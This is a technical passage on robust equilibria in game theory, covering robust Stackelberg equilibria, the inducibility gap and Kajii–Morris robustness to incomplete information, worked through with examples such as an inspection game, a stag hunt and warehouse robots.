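*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) lets the follower choose any response whose payoff is less than η below the follower's best. The leader picks the commitment that gives it the highest payoff when the follower chooses whichever of these responses is worst for the leader. In a one-shot game, the earlier bound on the gain from deviating implies that η must be just over 2δ to cover every change of size δ in the follower's rewards.

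How much payoff the leader gives up for this protection depends on what Gan and colleagues call the inducibility gap, Δ. This is the largest number such that, for each of the follower's actions, the leader has a commitment that makes the follower prefer that action to every other by at least that amount. If all payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and η is below Δ, the leader gives up at most η/Δ.

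The proof starts from the standard commitment, under which the follower's best response is some action j. By definition of the gap, another commitment makes the follower prefer j to every other response by at least Δ. If the leader mixes the two, with weight 1 − η/Δ on the standard commitment and η/Δ on the other, the follower prefers j by at least η. The leader then doesn't need to guard against other responses, because none is close enough to the follower's best, and it departs from the standard commitment only with probability η/Δ.

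For δ = 0.1 in the inspection game, this means inspecting just over 52% of the time rather than 50%. This lowers the principal's payoff only from 2.5 to 2.4 and avoids a possible loss of 10.

The principal loses little by protecting itself because it can widen the worker's margin by inspecting more. Agent 1 can't do this in the game with Left and Right, since agent 2 prefers Left by 0.01 whatever agent 1 does. The gap is −0.01 because no commitment makes Right the better choice. Once η exceeds 0.01, agent 1 has to play Down, and its guaranteed payoff drops from 1 to 0. Gan and colleagues note that the standard analysis can delete an action that is never a best response, but doing so here would remove Right, the action agent 1 should worry about.

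The problem is harder with several followers, who may have more than one equilibrium among themselves. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) has the leader guard against whichever equilibrium the followers select. It uses approximate equilibria because the followers' set of equilibria is very sensitive to the leader's policy.

### Large changes that are unlikely

So far, the uncertainty has been about the size of a change. Agent 1 might instead believe that agent 2's rewards are almost certainly the same as before but could be completely different. *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) studies this kind of uncertainty by considering every game in which, with probability at least 1 − ε, all players have their original payoffs and know it. In the remaining cases, payoffs can be anything, and players may have private information about what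 has happened. An equilibrium of the original game is robust if, for small enough ε, every such game has an equilibrium that produces nearly the same distribution of joint actions.

An outcome is p-dominant if each player i's action in it is a best response whenever player i believes, with probability at least pᵢ, that all the others will play their actions in that outcome. For a p-dominant outcome to be robust, it is sufficient that the pᵢ add up to less than 1.

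Take a coordination game in which two agents get 1 each for matching on the first action and 0.5 each for matching on the second. The first action is best for an agent that gives the other at least a 1/3 chance of playing it, so the sum is 2/3. Suppose that with probability 1%, agent 2's reward changes so that it always plays the second action. Agent 1 abandons the first action only when it is more than 2/3 sure that agent 2 has done so. The situations in which this happens can therefore include unchanged cases with a total probability of at most half of 1%. Agent 2 may react to agent 1's switch in further cases worth at most half of that, and so on. The total is at most

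1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%,

so there is an equilibrium in which the agents still match on the first action at least 98% of the time. If matching on the second action paid more than matching on the first, each group of cases could be larger than the last, and the doubt could spread to every case.

### A strict equilibrium that isn't robust

In the working-paper version, Kajii and Morris (1995) give a game whose only Nash equilibrium is strict but not robust. Three players sit in a circle, and each chooses Heads, Tails or Safe. A player that chooses Safe always gets 0.25. A player that chooses Heads or Tails gets 1 if the previous player in the circle chooses the opposite side, −1 if that player chooses the same side, and 0 if that player chooses Safe. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses Safe, and a player that deviates gets 0 instead of 0.25.

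A player will nevertheless choose Tails if it is more than 5/8 sure that the previous player shows Heads, and Heads if it is more than 5/8 sure that the previous player shows Tails. The following construction, made for this reference, uses this fact to spread a small doubt to all three players. Somebody draws a number from 0, 1, 2 and so on, each slightly less likely than the one before. Player 1's reward changes only if the number is 0 or 1, and then Heads is always best for player 1. Each player learns only which of its own blocks of numbers contains the one drawn.

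| Player | Blocks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1, 2–4, 5–7, … |
| 2 | 0–2, 3–5, 6–8, … |
| 3 | 0–3, 4–6, 7–9, … |

When player 2 learns that the number is between 0 and 2, it is more than 2/3 sure that player 1's reward has changed, so it plays Tails. When player 3 learns that the number is between 0 and 3, it is more than 3/4 sure that player 2 has learned that the number is between 0 and 2, so it plays Heads. In its block from 2 to 4, player 1's reward hasn't changed, but it plays Tails because it is more than 2/3 sure that player 3 plays Heads. The same kind of reasoning applies to every later block, so nobody ever plays Safe, however unlikely the original change is.

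In this case, the players earn about 0.33 each, more than the 0.25 from Safe. So the example shows that a tiny doubt can overturn a prediction, but not that the doubt must cause harm.

Whether an equilibrium survives a small chance that payoffs have changed depends on what the players know about one another. *Refinements and higher-order beliefs* (Kajii and Morris, 2019) explains that every strict equilibrium survives if it is very likely that all players are nearly certain that payoffs are unchanged, nearly certain that the others are nearly certain, and so on. Publishing agent 2's reward function after every update would be one way to create this shared knowledge. Strict equilibria also survive if the players' private information becomes independent as the change becomes unlikely.

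Shared rewards also help. Morris and Ui (2025), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, report that in one-shot games with a potential function, an equilibrium is always robust if it is the only one that maximises the potential. So if agents have a common reward and a single best joint action, that action is robust. They extend the theory to games in which players are already unsure of the state. In their example, two players should match actions in one state and differ in the other, but neither knows the state. No ordinary equilibrium of that game is robust, and the robust outcome relies on correlated signals to coordinate the players' actions.

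Robustness in this sense doesn't protect against small changes that are certain. In the game with Left and Right, agent 1 prefers Up if it is at least 50% sure of Left, and agent 2 prefers Left whatever it expects agent 1 to do. The pᵢ add up to 0.5, so the pair (Up, Left) is robust. If there is a 1% chance that agent 2's reward for Right has risen by 0.02, agent 1 still plays Up and earns 0.98 on average. But if the change is certain, agent 2 always plays Right.

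### What the remedies cost

The table compares what each approach requires and what agent 1 may have to give up.

| Approach | What agent 1 needs | What it may give up | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Nash equilibrium | A set of possible rewards of its own | Nothing if all rewards have the same error limit | Can be as hard as general Nash equilibrium even in zero-sum games |
| Strategically robust equilibrium | A limit on agent 2's policy movement | Up to the whole advantage over its security strategy | No harder than Nash equilibrium |
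| Robust Stackelberg equilibrium | A limit on agent 2's reward change, and the ability to commit | About 2δ/Δ at most, if 2δ is below Δ | NP-hard even to approximate closely |
| Robustness to incomplete information | A very low probability of change | The advantage of a better but fragile equilibrium | A simple check for p-dominance |

The computational requirements are worst cases. Gan and colleagues' exact algorithm takes time that grows exponentially with the number of the follower's actions but only polynomially with the number of the leader's, so it is practical when the follower has few actions. They also construct a game in which two simpler solutions, the standard commitment and the security strategy, each guarantee the leader at least 0.25 less than the robust one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

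Choosing a robust equilibrium can also mean accepting a worse outcome. In the stag hunt described earlier, suppose a hare is worth 3 instead of 2, and a shared stag is still worth 4 to each hunter. Hunting a stag is then worthwhile only for a hunter who is at least 75% sure that the other will hunt it too. Hunting a hare is best for a hunter who is at least 25% sure that the other will hunt a hare. Only the hare equilibrium is robust, and it gives each hunter 1 less than the stag equilibrium.

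Whether agent 1 should guard against a change in agent 2's behavior depends on how quickly agent 1 can adapt. In the warehouse, suppose robot 2 may switch permanently to entering the aisle. If robot 1 can never change its policy, using the aisle is worth 30 without the switch and 14.7 with it. Going round is always worth 20, so it is better only if the probability of a switch is above 65%. If robot 1 can react after one collision, using the aisle is worth 19 with the switch, and going round from the start is better only if that probability is above 91%.
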